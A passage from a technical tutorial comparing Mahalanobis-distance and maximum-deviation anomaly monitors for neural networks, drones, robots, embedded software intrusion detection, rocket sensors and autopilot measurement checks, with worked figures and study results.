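A later comparison comes closer to answering the question. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, tested 19 monitors on a network trained on handwritten digits. One of them used Gaussian intervals for individual neurons, and two used Mahalanobis distance, in a standard and a modified version. The scores are on the same scale as in the earlier image tests, where guessing would score 50:

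| Unfamiliar pictures | Gaussian intervals | Standard Mahalanobis | Modified Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 48 | 62 | 66 |
| Increased contrast | 44 | 64 | 49 |
| Inverted colours | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rotated digits | 43 | 69 | 67 |
| Japanese characters | 16 | 98 | 97 |

Both versions of the Mahalanobis distance did better in every row. The score of 0 is suspicious, however, because it means the interval monitor separated the two kinds of picture perfectly but ranked them the wrong way round. A monitor based on nearest neighbours also scored 0 on that row, so the software may have reversed the scores of some monitors. If so, the interval monitor's scores would be 52, 56, 100, 57 and 84. It would then match both Mahalanobis monitors on inverted colours and score higher than the modified version on contrast, but still score lower in the other comparisons.

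This test covers one small network and does not include the maximum-deviation monitor of Lukina and colleagues. Azeem and colleagues left out the box monitor because the score requires a single threshold that can be varied, which the box monitor lacks. The maximum-deviation monitor has one, so it could be compared directly with the Mahalanobis distance. The rankings also changed with the type of picture. The monitor that scored highest on added noise, with 89, scored 0 on inverted colours.

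### Counting the signals outside their intervals

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any signal leaves its interval gives more false alarms as signals are added. With 100 independent Gaussian signals and a limit of three standard deviations for each, about 24 per cent of normal readings have at least one signal outside its interval.

One solution is to widen the intervals. For 100 such signals, a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations reduces the false alarm rate to 1 per cent. Another is to keep the narrower intervals and tolerate a few violations. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues do this in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. They fit Gaussian models to neurons, and their monitor raises an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons leave their intervals. They report that it performs better than monitors based on recorded ranges.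 A later paper, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (2024), combines the two kinds of monitor.

If the monitor in the example tolerates two violations, it raises an alarm on only about 0.26 per cent of normal readings, because three or more independent signals rarely leave their intervals together. Correlated signals do so more often. If all 100 always moved together, they would all leave their intervals at once, and tolerating two violations would make no difference.

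Counting the signals outside their intervals suits faults that disturb many signals slightly, such as an unfamiliar picture that shifts the values of many neurons. It is less suitable for a drone with one broken sensor. If the altimeter reads 15 standard deviations too high and every other signal stays in its interval, the count is one and the alarm never sounds. Adding a second, much wider interval for each signal, and sounding the alarm if any signal leaves it, would catch this fault while still tolerating small violations.

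### Boxes in formal verification

Box monitors are also used in *formal verification*, or proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain outputs. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) developed a box monitor for this purpose at about the same time as Henzinger and colleagues. They studied a network from Audi that reads camera images and suggests the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

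A direct proof faces two obstacles. The network is too large to analyse from its input, which can contain millions of pixels, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed only the last part of the network:

1. They chose a layer near the output and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron while the network processed images from a stretch of German motorway.
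2. They trained a second network to recognise a bend to the right from the neuron values in that layer.
3. They used a solver to search the whole box for any combination of values at which the second network reports a right bend and the first suggests steering far to the left.

If the solver proves that no such combination exists, the property holds as long as the neuron values stay inside the box. A box monitor checks this condition while the car is driving, and an alarm means the proof no longer applies.

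Boxes are convenient here because each bound is a linear inequality. The layers after the box were linear or piecewise linear, so the whole search became a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem for which solvers exist. A limit on D² accepts readings inside an ellipsoid, which makes it a quadratic inequality that this kind of solver cannot use directly.

The maximum-deviation form keeps this advantage with either scale, because its accepted region is also a box, whose sides lie rᵢ times the threshold from the centre. After principal component analysis the bounds are still linear, and the engineer can check several clusters one at a time. However, raising the threshold after a false alarm enlarges the box, so the engineer has to repeat the proof.

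Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network would not suggest steering far to the left on a right bend, as long as the neuron values stayed within their bounds. They could not prove that it would never suggest steering straight ahead. The proof also does not cover right bends that the second network fails to recognise.

They also found that plain boxes often contained too many combinations of values that never occur in practice, which can make a proof fail even if the network is safe on real images. In some cases they therefore also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. These bounds are linear too, and they exclude some of the combinations that never occur, with far fewer conditions than an octagon, which has bounds for every pair of neurons.

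## What each form detects and misses

The maximum-deviation form checks each signal separately. The Mahalanobis distance is the largest standardised deviation among all weighted sums of the signals, including the individual signals and combinations such as the difference between two wheel speeds.

To see why, give the signals any weights a. The combination aᵀx has mean aᵀμ and variance aᵀΣa, so its deviation in standard deviations is

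|aᵀ(x − μ)| / √(aᵀΣa)

Let C be the Cholesky factor of Σ, and let u = C⁻¹(x − μ) and b = Cᵀa. The length of u is D. The deviation is then |bᵀu|/|b|, the length of u's projection onto b. A projection cannot be longer than u, so the deviation is at most D. It equals D when b points along u, which happens when a = Σ⁻¹(x − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance D is the largest deviation, in standard deviations, over all weighted combinations of the signals. A signal's z-score is the deviation of the combination with weight 1 on that signal and 0 on the rest. The largest z-score covers only these single-signal combinations, so it can never exceed D.

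For the two wheels with a correlation of 0.9, each signal at (2, −2) is 2 standard deviations from its mean. D is the number of standard deviations between the most deviant linear combination of the signals and its mean. Here that combination is the first speed minus the second, which equals 4 and has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so D is 4/0.447 = 8.94. For the drone with a low current at high motor speed, the combination in z-scores is roughly speed − 1.04 × current + 0.26 × tilt. Its value is 2.04 and its standard deviation is 0.67, so D is 3.03, while the largest deviation of any single signal is 1 standard deviation.

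For d uncorrelated signals, D is at most √d times the maximum deviation. When signals are correlated, D can be much larger, up to √(d/λ) times the maximum deviation, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. For two signals with a correlation of 0.9, λ is 0.1, and the point (2, −2) reaches this limit with D = 2 × √(2/0.1) ≈ 8.94.

The inequality is guaranteed only if both forms use the same means and standard deviations and D uses the full inverse of Σ. With a pseudo-inverse, D can be 0 while the maximum deviation is 2 when two perfectly correlated wheels disagree. The inequality can also fail with range scales measured from the midpoint, because a reading at the mean has D = 0 but may not be at the midpoint.

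### Detection at the same false alarm rate

D is never smaller than the maximum, but its threshold is also higher, so its larger value does not make it a better detector. For 100 independent Gaussian signals and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 135.8 for D², or 11.65 for D, and about 3.89 for the maximum. Each signal exceeds 3.89 in about 1 in 10,000 normal readings.

If a fault shifts one signal by 5 standard deviations, the maximum detects it in about 87 per cent of readings and D in only 26 per cent. The other 99 signals add about 99 to D², give or take 14, so the faulty signal typically has to contribute another 37 to trigger the alarm, which requires it to deviate by about 6.1 standard deviations.

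If a fault instead shifts every signal by 0.7, D detects it in 74 per cent of readings and the maximum detects it in 7 per cent. The average D² rises from 100 to 149, but a signal centred at 0.7 rarely reaches 3.89.

For independent signals, D's chance of detecting a fault depends only on the sum of the squared shifts. The next table keeps that sum at 49 and spreads it over more and more signals:

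| Signals shifted | Shift in each (standard deviations) | Detected by the maximum | Detected by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 82% | 74% |
| 9 | 2.33 | 43% | 74% |
| 25 | 1.4 | 15% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 7% | 74% |

The two forms break even at about five signals.

Correlations between signals can reverse this comparison. A shift of δ in one signal raises the average D² by δ² times that signal's variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²). If the other signals predict 80 per cent of its variance, a shift of 5 adds 125 instead of 25, and D detects it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The maximum still detects it about 87 per cent of the time. The two perform equally well when the other signals predict roughly 58 per cent of the faulty signal's variance. On a machine whose sensor readings largely predict one another, D may therefore be the better detector even for a single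 broken sensor.

Correlations can also make D miss a fault. If every pair of the 100 signals has a correlation of 0.5, the signals often rise together in normal operation. A shift of 0.7 in all of them then adds less than 1 to the average D², and D detects the shift barely more often than it raises false alarms. The maximum does little better, detecting the shift at most 7 per cent of the time.

Some faults change only the relation between signals. If a worn coupling lowered the correlation between the two wheel speeds from 0.9 to 0.5, while each speed varied as much as before, about 20 per cent of readings would exceed the 1 per cent threshold for D², but the largest single deviation would hardly change.

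### Sparse and dense changes in theory

Statisticians call a change *sparse* if it affects few signals and *dense* if it affects many. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares a test based on the sum of squared deviations, which is D² for independent signals, with one based on the largest deviation.

When only one of p signals shifts, the shift must be about p^(1/4) for the sum of squares to detect it reliably, and about √(2 ln p) for the maximum to do so. These thresholds are 31.6 and 5.3 for a million signals, and 3.2 and 3.0 for 100 signals. The formulas are too rough to show the gap in the example above because they leave out constant factors.

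They also found that, as the number of signals, p, grows, the sum of squares is close to the best possible test when at least about √p signals shift, and the maximum is close to the best when at most about p^(1/4) do. For 10,000 signals, the limits are 100 or more for the sum and 10 or fewer for the maximum. For 100 signals, they are 10 and about 3, which fall on either side of the break-even point in the table.

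Neither test is better in general. The sum of squares has the best guaranteed detection rate against all changes whose squared shifts add up to at least a given amount, while, for large numbers of signals, the maximum has the best guaranteed rate against all changes whose largest shift reaches a given size.

Between the two limits, *higher criticism*, an idea of the statistician John Tukey, can succeed where both tests fail. For every possible cutoff, it counts the signals beyond the cutoff, subtracts the number expected in normal operation and divides by the count's standard deviation in normal operation. The score is the largest result over all cutoffs. With 100 signals, about 4.6 normally lie more than 2 standard deviations from their means, and this count has a standard deviation of about 2.1. If 12 do, the result for that cutoff is about 3.6. The monitor of Hashemi and colleagues, which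 counts the neurons outside their intervals, does something similar with one fixed cutoff.

### Combinations that never occurred

The maximum misses readings that are normal in every signal but combine values that never occurred together. If all 100 independent signals are 3 standard deviations from their means, the reading passes because the maximum deviation is only 3, although D is 30. When both forms have a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the box that the maximum accepts has about 10²² times the volume of the ball that D accepts. Nearly all of the extra volume is space where normal readings practically never fall.

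D can miss a large deviation in a single signal. Its region includes readings with one signal 11 standard deviations from its mean and the other 99 exactly at theirs, because D² is then only 121.

The corners of a box are the places where every signal is near one of its bounds. Cheng and colleagues, in their work on corners, tested box monitors for two image classifiers. The one for handwritten digits watched 40 neurons, so its box had about 10¹² corners, and the one for traffic signs watched 84, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵. A program cannot check that many corners one at a time, so they used a compact code:

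1. Describe each neuron's value by a few bits. With three bits, 000 means close to the lower bound, 111 means close to the upper bound, and 001 and 011 cover the space between.
2. Join the bits for all neurons into one string per training picture, and store the whole set of strings in a *binary decision diagram*, a data structure that can represent huge sets of strings without listing them.
3. Build the set of all corners in the same way, and remove the corners that contain training data.
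4. Remove the corners whose strings differ from a training string in no more than a chosen number of bits.

In the two-neuron example, two corners are empty. The string for one, 111000, differs by one bit from the string of a training picture, 011000. The string for the other, 000111, differs by at least two bits from that of every training picture, so it is the better corner to test.

The overconfidence described earlier appeared in a test of 1,000 empty corners, with ten sets of neuron values from each. For the digit classifier, retraining lowered the average probability at these corners to one in ten, the same as guessing at random among ten digits. Accuracy on test pictures hardly changed, going from 98.8 to 98.84 per cent.

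It is less clear how often a real picture would land in such a corner. Cheng and colleagues produced pictures that did by altering training pictures step by step, and the classifier labelled one of them, an altered "1", as a "4". Such pictures became difficult to find when they defined the corners narrowly, though a failed search did not prove that none existed. Their remedy does not change the monitor, which still accepts readings in the corner. The designer relies instead on the classifier's low confidence to reveal the problem.

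A monitor can also record the combinations themselves. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes one that stores which neurons were on and off for each training picture, and raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of neurons. Such a coarse code can miss a good deal. If "on" meant "above the mean", about 14 per cent of normal readings for the two correlated wheels would have one wheel on and the other off, so the monitor would accept (2, −2). The tutorial also mentions a version with four intervals per neuron. With boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, fewer than one normal reading in a million would combine the top interval for the first wheel with the bottom one for the second, so the monitor would almost certainly reject (2, −2).

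### Cost, data and estimation errors

With a stored inverse, D takes about d² multiplications per reading, or about half that with the Cholesky factor. The maximum takes about d divisions. For a drone with 100 signals and ten readings a second, D needs at most about 100,000 multiplications a second, which even a cheap processor can handle easily. The difference matters more for neural networks. For a layer with 2,048 features, D needs about 4.2 million multiplications per picture, while the maximum needs about 2,048 divisions. Using a separate covariance matrix for each category multiplies both the work and the storage for D by the number of categories.

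Data requirements usually matter more. For 100 signals, the maximum requires estimating 100 means and 100 standard deviations, while D requires estimating 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. With 200 independent Gaussian reference readings, estimation errors raise the maximum's false alarm rate from 1 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. With the same data, D would flag about 97 per cent of normal readings at its standard threshold, as calculated earlier.

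Resetting the threshold on held-out data can correct the false alarm rate but does not restore the lost sensitivity. With 200 reference readings and thresholds reset to an actual false alarm rate of 1 per cent, D detects a shift of 0.7 in every signal about 36 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent. The maximum's detection rate for a shift of 5 in one signal falls only from 87 to 84 per cent.

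D is also sensitive to errors in individual correlations. If the true correlation between the two wheels is 0.9, D² at (2, −2) is 80. An estimate of 0.8 would halve it to 40, and an estimate of 0.99 would raise it to 800. The maximum deviation is 2 in all three cases because it doesn't use the correlation, so it avoids these errors but gains nothing from an accurate estimate.

### Finding the signal behind an alarm

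When the maximum raises an alarm, the signal with the largest deviation is the obvious place to start. This works well for a single broken sensor but can mislead after a dense fault, because the signal that crosses the threshold may be no more faulty than the rest. A working sensor can also have the largest deviation, for example a temperature sensor next to a failing pump.

D does not identify a signal, so an engineer who uses it needs a second calculation.

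The split proposed by Mason and colleagues depends on the order of the signals, so a complete analysis has to consider every order. The d! orders contain d × 2^(d−1) different terms in total, which is 12 for three signals, 5,120 for ten and about 6 × 10³¹ for 100. With many signals, the engineer can examine only some of the terms, such as each signal alone and each signal given all the others. Their *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals* (1997) gives further examples of the split.

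A simpler split multiplies each signal's deviation by the matching entry of Σ⁻¹(x − μ). These contributions add up to D² and do not depend on the order of the signals. For the drone's low-current reading, they are 4.5 for motor speed, 4.67 for current and 0 for tilt, which points to the mismatch between speed and current. But a contribution can be negative, as with the two wheels at (2, 1), where the contributions are 11.6 and −4.2.

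The size of a signal's contribution also has to be judged against what is normal for that signal. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) uses a split of this kind and sets a limit for each contribution from its distribution in normal operation. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) describes another method, which first finds the principal component that is outside its limits and then the signals that weigh most in it. This helps when the component has a physical meaning, such as overall load.

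When two wheel speeds disagree, no calculation from those two alone can show which wheel is at fault, but comparing them with a third can. Suppose three wheel speeds have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the first is 2 standard deviations above its mean while the others are at their means. The first wheel's speed differs from the value predicted from the other two by 5.2 standard deviations of the prediction error. The second and third each differ by only 2.5, because the faulty reading distorts their predictions. The first wheel has the largest error, which identifies it as the faulty one.

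### The maximum after a transformation

A hybrid can first transform the signals to take account of correlations and then take the maximum. The result depends on the transformation, even though D does not. In this table, the two wheels have a correlation of 0.9, and at (2, 0) only the first wheel deviates:

| Score | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest deviation of a signal | 2 | 2 |
| Largest after whitening along the principal axes | 8.94 | 4.47 |
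| Largest after whitening with Σ^(−1/2) | 6.32 | 3.89 |
| Largest after whitening with the Cholesky factor | 8.72 | 4.13 |
| Largest error when predicting each signal from all the others | 8.72 | 4.59 |
| D | 8.94 | 4.59 |

Whitening along the principal axes works best for faults that lie along one axis. A fault in one sensor may spread over many axes, and then the earlier table applies with axes in place of signals. If such a fault contributes 49 to D², spread evenly over 25 axes, the maximum detects it only 15 per cent of the time.

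Prediction errors are better suited to single-sensor faults. If only one signal deviates from its mean, its standardised error when predicted from all the others equals D. The threshold for 100 signals can stay at 3.89, well below D's 11.65. If a signal with a variance inflation factor of 2 shifts by 5 standard deviations, its typical error is 5 × √2 ≈ 7.1. Checking the prediction errors therefore detects the fault about 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for D and 87 per cent for the maximum of the original signals.

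*Two-Sample Tests for High Dimensional Means with Thresholding and Data Transformation* (2014) reports a similar benefit for tests that compare the means of two groups. Its method multiplies the data by an estimate of Σ⁻¹, which gives the same prediction errors apart from their scale, and then adds up only the squared values above a cutoff. The paper reports that this sum gives a more powerful test than the maximum after the same transformation.

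The prediction errors can miss a fault that moves correlated signals together. At (2, 2), each wheel is less than half a standard deviation from its prediction. The engineer should therefore keep the original deviations in the maximum as well. This hybrid also needs the inverse covariance matrix, so it loses the plain maximum's advantage of needing little computation and data.

### Distances within groups, and both alarms together

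A second hybrid divides the signals into groups, such as one for each motor, calculates a Mahalanobis distance within each group and raises an alarm if any distance is too large. For 100 signals, ten groups of ten need 550 variances and covariances instead of 5,050. With 200 reference readings, the average D² of a new normal reading in each group is about 6 per cent too high, compared with 104 per cent for a single distance over all the signals. The alarm also narrows the search to one group. But the monitor ignores correlations between groups, so it would miss the mismatched wheels if they were in different groups.

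The third option is to run D and the maximum side by side, each with half the permitted false alarms. For 100 signals and a total of 1 per cent, this raises the threshold for D² from 135.8 to 140.2 and the threshold for the maximum from 3.89 to about 4.06. With independent signals and known means and variances, the detection rates are:

| Monitor, with 1% false alarms in total | One signal shifts by 5 | Every signal shifts by 0.7 | All ten signals in one group shift by 2.2 |
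|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| Maximum | 87% | 7% | 39% |
| Largest of ten group distances | 67% | 22% | 99% |
| D and maximum together | 83% | 66% | 69% |

Grouping signals works very well if a fault affects exactly the signals the engineer grouped, and is a middling choice otherwise. Running both alarms does 4 percentage points worse on the sparse fault and 8 points worse on the dense one than the better form for each. That loss seems small for a machine with plenty of reference data whose likely faults are unclear.

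Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables*, calculate one p-value for the sum of squares and another for the maximum, then use the smaller one. For a total false alarm rate of α, the cutoff is 1 − √(1 − α), or 0.501 per cent when α is 1 per cent. This cutoff relies on the sum and the maximum being nearly independent when there are many signals, which they prove for Gaussian signals whose correlations are not too strong. It can fail for signals with infinite variance, because the largest value then dominates the sum. A cutoff of α/2 needs no such assumption and is only slightly stricter.

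In one set of simulations, the combined test had false alarm rates between 3.9 and 6.9 per cent, against a target of 5. The simulations used 200 to 600 signals, samples of 100 or 200 readings and three distributions. The tests check whether the mean of a whole sample has moved, which for a machine means checking a batch of readings. The sum of squares in these tests divides by the variances alone, because the covariance matrix has no inverse when signals outnumber readings. The results therefore support combining the maximum with a distance that ignores correlations, but they are weaker evidence for combining it with the full D.

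Several later papers merge the two p-values with the *Cauchy combination*, which converts each p-value to cot(πp) and averages the results. *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) uses it instead of taking the smaller p-value because earlier work found it more powerful. *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (2025) applies it to readings that depend on earlier ones, as a machine's readings do.

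The Cauchy combination has a serious flaw for monitoring. It converts p-values near 0 to large positive numbers and those near 1 to large negative numbers, which can cancel. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) adds a condition to rule this out when it proves that the combined test works, but the condition can fail on a machine. Suppose a software fault freezes 99 of 100 signals at their means while the last one reads 5 standard deviations too high. The maximum has a p-value of about 0.00006, which should trigger an alarm. But D² is only 25, far below its usual value of about 100, so its p-value is almost exactly 1. The Cauchy combination therefore raises no alarm, whereas taking the smaller p-value would catch the fault.

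## Monitoring vehicles, machines and embedded software

Most of the detection rates in the last section assume Gaussian signals and a known covariance matrix. Engineers who monitor real machines can't rely on either assumption, so they have adapted the distance in several ways.

### Two signals on a drone and a vacuum cleaner

Lin and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on a commercial drone with 56 signals and a vacuum-cleaning robot with 22. The robot's signals included ten sonar sensors, four bumpers, and the target and actual speeds. They used one normal run of each machine as reference data. A program searched each run for groups of signals whose values depended on one another, and the monitor used only two of the signals the program found.

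They set the threshold so that at least 93 per cent of the distances in the normal run fell below it. This gave a threshold of 15 for the drone and 0.081 for the robot. With two Gaussian signals, the threshold would be about 2.3 for either machine, so the readings were probably far from Gaussian.

In one drone recording, a sensor's output dropped rapidly to zero, and the monitor flagged 59 of the 64 readings during the fault. In another, a sensor froze at a normal value for 100 readings. The monitor missed this fault completely when it used the raw values. When Lin and colleagues gave the monitor the change from each reading to the next, it raised an alarm, but only near the end of the fault.

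They also tied the robot to a loaded cart with a slack fishing line. The distance rose when the line tightened and the robot slowed or stopped. When they stuck a coin to one wheel, the distance crossed the threshold about every five seconds, when the coin touched the floor.

The choice of signals had a large effect on the drone's false alarm rate:

| Signals used | Reference flight | Another normal flight | Flight with the falling sensor |
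|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated signals | 0.71% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| Four correlated signals | 3.97% | 1.19% | 21.81% |
| Uncorrelated signals | 2.06% | 34.29% | 60.17% |

The formula for Mahalanobis distance does not require correlated signals, although Lin and colleagues conclude that the distance needs them to work. In their table, the uncorrelated signals caused few false alarms on the flight used as reference data and many on the other two. These false alarms may have occurred because the signals' normal values differed from flight to flight, as engine temperature or the drone's mass might, rather than because the signals were uncorrelated. If so, more reference flights could have solved the problem.

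### Changes instead of raw readings

Khalastchi and colleagues used the moving window of recent readings described earlier to avoid comparing one flight with another. They also replaced the raw readings with changes in those readings, because that is mostly how a robot's actions show up. A drone that dives gains speed as it loses height, whatever its starting height. Speed and height may therefore be only weakly correlated over a flight even though their changes are closely related.

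Monitoring changes in readings also makes some frozen sensors detectable. Suppose the changes in a drone's altimeter and satellite height average zero and have a correlation of 0.9. In level flight, both changes are close to zero, so a stuck altimeter looks normal. If the drone then climbs and the satellite height changes by two standard deviations while the altimeter's change stays at zero, D is 4.59. The need to wait for such a change may explain why the monitor of Lin and colleagues took so long to detect the frozen sensor.

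For each new reading, the method of Khalastchi and colleagues works as follows:

1. Subtract the previous reading, and convert each signal's change to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of that signal's recent values.
2. For each signal, form a group of the signals whose correlation with it in the window is above a limit, in either direction.
3. Calculate the Mahalanobis distance within each group.
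4. Raise an alarm if any group's distance is larger than that of every reading in the window.

The groups have to be updated during the flight because correlations change. When the wings are level, moving the control stick back and forth makes the drone climb or descend. When the drone banks steeply, the same movement mostly turns it, so the stick then correlates with heading instead of height.

The largest test used 15 flights in the FlightGear simulator, with 23 signals recorded four times a second. Each flight had four to six faults in the airspeed indicator, altimeter or compass, and each fault lasted 35 seconds. The monitor detected every fault, with a false alarm rate of 6.4 per cent. A version that compared all the signals with a complete earlier flight raised an alarm on every reading. A version that put all the signals into one distance but kept the moving window rarely raised an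 alarm, even during faults.

A rate of 6.4 per cent still means about 920 false alarms an hour. It also makes the perfect detection rate less impressive, because a fault counted as detected if the monitor flagged at least one reading during it. Each fault lasted 140 readings, so a monitor that flagged 6.4 per cent of readings at random would have detected 99.99 per cent of the faults. Fewer faults would be detected by chance if the false alarms came in bursts, but a stricter measure would have been more informative. Khalastchi and colleagues also chose the correlation limit of 0.5 because it worked best on average over the same 15 flights.

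They compared the method with the local outlier factor, which judges a reading by how densely its nearest neighbours are packed. They chose both thresholds in hindsight to detect every fault with as few false alarms as possible, and the Mahalanobis method had fewer false alarms on the simulator, the drone and the robot. Its advantage on the robot may be because the recordings lasted only 96 seconds, which left the local outlier factor few close neighbours to compare.

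The monitor's highest false alarm rate, just over 9 per cent, came from a drone flight with a frozen sensor that correlated weakly with all the others. To include that sensor in a group, Khalastchi and colleagues had to lower the minimum correlation required, which also let in unrelated signals.

### Counting a program's system calls

A *system call* is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to read a file or open a network connection. Embedded software, which runs inside a device such as a drone, often repeats the same task and so makes similar calls each time. In *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection*, Yoon, Mohan and colleagues (2015) count how often each type of call occurs in one run of a program and use these counts as the signals.

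Their test program resembled software for a surveillance drone. Once a second, it took a picture, compressed it, uploaded it in about half of the runs and wrote a log entry. They ran it 2,000 times on a simulated computer without any attack to collect reference data. It used 14 types of call, and the counts of ten of them varied. A version of k-means that uses Mahalanobis distance then sorted the runs into five clusters. The table shows the average count of three types of call, with the standard deviation in brackets:

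| Cluster | Runs | Write | Read | Socket (network connection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs together | 2,000 | 29.5 (10.6) | 101.2 (10.1) | 2.0 (1.0) |
| Small image, no upload | 490 | 17.4 (1.2) | 91 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Medium image, no upload | 335 | 21.2 (1.1) | 91 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Large image, no upload | 150 | 25.6 (1.6) | 91 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Small to medium image, upload | 519 | 33.6 (2.5) | 108.3 (1.3) | 3 (0) |
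| Medium to large image, upload | 506 | 43.7 (4.5) | 113.4 (2.3) | 3 (0) |

The number of write calls varies because larger images need more of them, so each extra write adds less to the distance. Ten extra writes are about 2.2 standard deviations in the last cluster but eight in the first. The number of socket calls never varied within a cluster, so a single extra call is highly suspicious. A count that never varies also makes the covariance matrix non-invertible, so this kind of monitor needs one of the repairs described earlier.

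The mix of calls can be unusual even when each count is normal. In both clusters with uploads, the average number of writes is 183 less than twice the average number of reads, and the standard deviation of writes is twice that of reads. Each extra block of image data therefore seems to need one read and two writes. Malicious code might read another file, adding four reads but no writes. In the last cluster, the read count might still be within two standard deviations of its mean, but the run would break this relation.

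Yoon and colleagues ran each type of attack 300 times:

| Attack | Detected | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Send stolen login details to the attacker | 100% | Extra network calls |
| Send the image to the attacker as well as the normal server | 100% | Extra network and file calls |
| Send the image to the attacker in a run with no normal upload | 1% | Almost none: the counts match a normal upload |
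| Erase the image before compression | 100% | Too few reads and writes |
| Open a command shell | 100% | A type of call absent from the reference data |

The monitor detected the command shell with a separate rule against new types of call, so that result does not show whether the distance can detect such an attack. Erasing the image required no system calls, but it raised an alarm because the black picture compressed to 15 kilobytes, while normal pictures took up 27 to 97 kilobytes. A faulty camera that produced black frames would probably cause the same alarm.

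The attack that escaped detection matches a cluster of normal runs, but the wrong one, like the gripper that closes when commanded to open. The same remedy applies, so if the program decides to skip the upload, the monitor should compare the run only with the clusters that have no upload.

Yoon and colleagues tried thresholds of 1.96 and 2.58 for D, intended to give false alarm rates of 5 and 1 per cent. On 2,000 new runs without attacks, the actual rates were 1.75 and 0.85 per cent. At one run a second, the lower rate still gives about 31 false alarms an hour.

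The formula for these thresholds is correct only for a single signal. With several signals, it usually sets the limit too low, as the three-sigma rule does. It probably worked here because the counts within each cluster vary almost entirely along one direction, with the size of the image. For a program with more varied behaviour, the engineer should set the threshold from held-out runs.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a monitor that flags unlikely sequences of calls. With sequences of up to five calls, it detected the same attacks as the distance, except that it missed every upload to the attacker in runs without a normal upload. With sequences of up to three, it also missed the erased images and the additional uploads. They recommend using both monitors, because the distance is computed from call counts, which do not record the order of calls. The distance is also available only after a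 run ends, which is too late to stop an attack that does its damage immediately.

### A time window for each sensor on a rocket

The signals in a Mahalanobis distance can also be successive readings from one sensor. In *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems*, Engelstad, Darr and colleagues (2026) apply this to a simulated system that loads a rocket with liquid oxygen and pressurises its tank with helium. Seven pressure and temperature sensors record for 1,250 seconds. The reference data are simulated runs without faults, with randomly varied starting pressures and temperatures.

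For each sensor, the method calculates the Mahalanobis distance between a window of readings, such as 20 in a row, and the same part of the sequence in the normal runs. A window counts as abnormal if the largest of the seven distances is above the value that 99 per cent of normal runs stay below. The method uses windows of 1, 20 and 100 readings because some faults last about a second and others continue for the whole simulation.

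This hybrid keeps the correlations over time. If a valve opens too slowly, every pressure in the window may be within its normal range while the curve has the wrong shape, and the covariance matrix can reveal this. The hybrid ignores correlations between sensors, so it can miss pressure and temperature curves that are normal individually but abnormal in combination.

Computing a separate Mahalanobis distance for each sensor requires much less data than computing a single distance for all of them. With seven sensors and 20 readings from each, a single distance would require estimating 9,870 variances and covariances, while seven separate distances require 1,470 in total.

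Engelstad and colleagues found that the distances needed for a given false alarm rate were often 30 or 40 per cent above the Gaussian values. They attribute this to the valves, which open and close at irregular times and put sharp bends in the curves. With 20 readings from one sensor, the 99 per cent threshold for D would be 6.13 for Gaussian data, and an increase of 30 to 40 per cent would raise it to between 8.0 and 8.6.

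Measurements that barely varied in the normal runs also caused trouble, because the distance flagged tiny deviations in them long after a valve had recovered. Engelstad and colleagues dealt with this by varying the simulated starting conditions more. Nobody can choose how much a real rocket's measurements normally vary, but adding a larger constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix would have a similar effect.

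They used the distance to correct the labels for training a neural network that identifies faults, not as a live alarm. To find when a fault began and ended, they calculated the distance for the windows before and after each moment and kept the smaller result, which requires readings taken after that moment. In one run, a valve failed for 1.47 seconds but the tank pressure took 31 seconds to return to normal, and the distance correctly marked the whole period as abnormal.

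With 15,000 simulated runs, the corrected labels raised the network's precision from 0.850 to 0.879 and its recall, the share of abnormal moments it found, from 0.665 to 0.820. However, the corrections appear to cover the test data as well as the training data, so part of the improvement may come from labels that are easier to predict.

### How autopilots reject measurements

Fornasier, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *An Equivariant Approach to Robust State Estimation for the ArduPilot Autopilot System*, note that most drone autopilots navigate with an *extended Kalman filter*. This program predicts the drone's position, speed and orientation from its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with other measurements, such as satellite position, air pressure and compass readings. A bad measurement would make the estimate worse, so the filter checks each one before using it.

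The check uses the *innovation*, which is the measurement minus the filter's prediction of it:

y = z − Hx

Here z is the measurement, x is the filter's estimate of the drone's state, and H converts that estimate into the expected measurement. The covariance matrix of the innovation is

S = HPHᵀ + R

where P is the uncertainty of the estimate and R is the sensor noise. The filter calculates S as it runs, so this kind of monitor needs no recording of normal flight. But S is only as good as the filter's model and its settings for sensor noise.

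The documentation for PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a *test ratio* for each kind of measurement. For velocity, horizontal position and the compass, it is the largest component of the innovation divided by a limit. The operator sets this limit, called a *gate*, as a number of standard deviations. If sᵢ is the standard deviation of component i and g is the gate, the ratio is in effect

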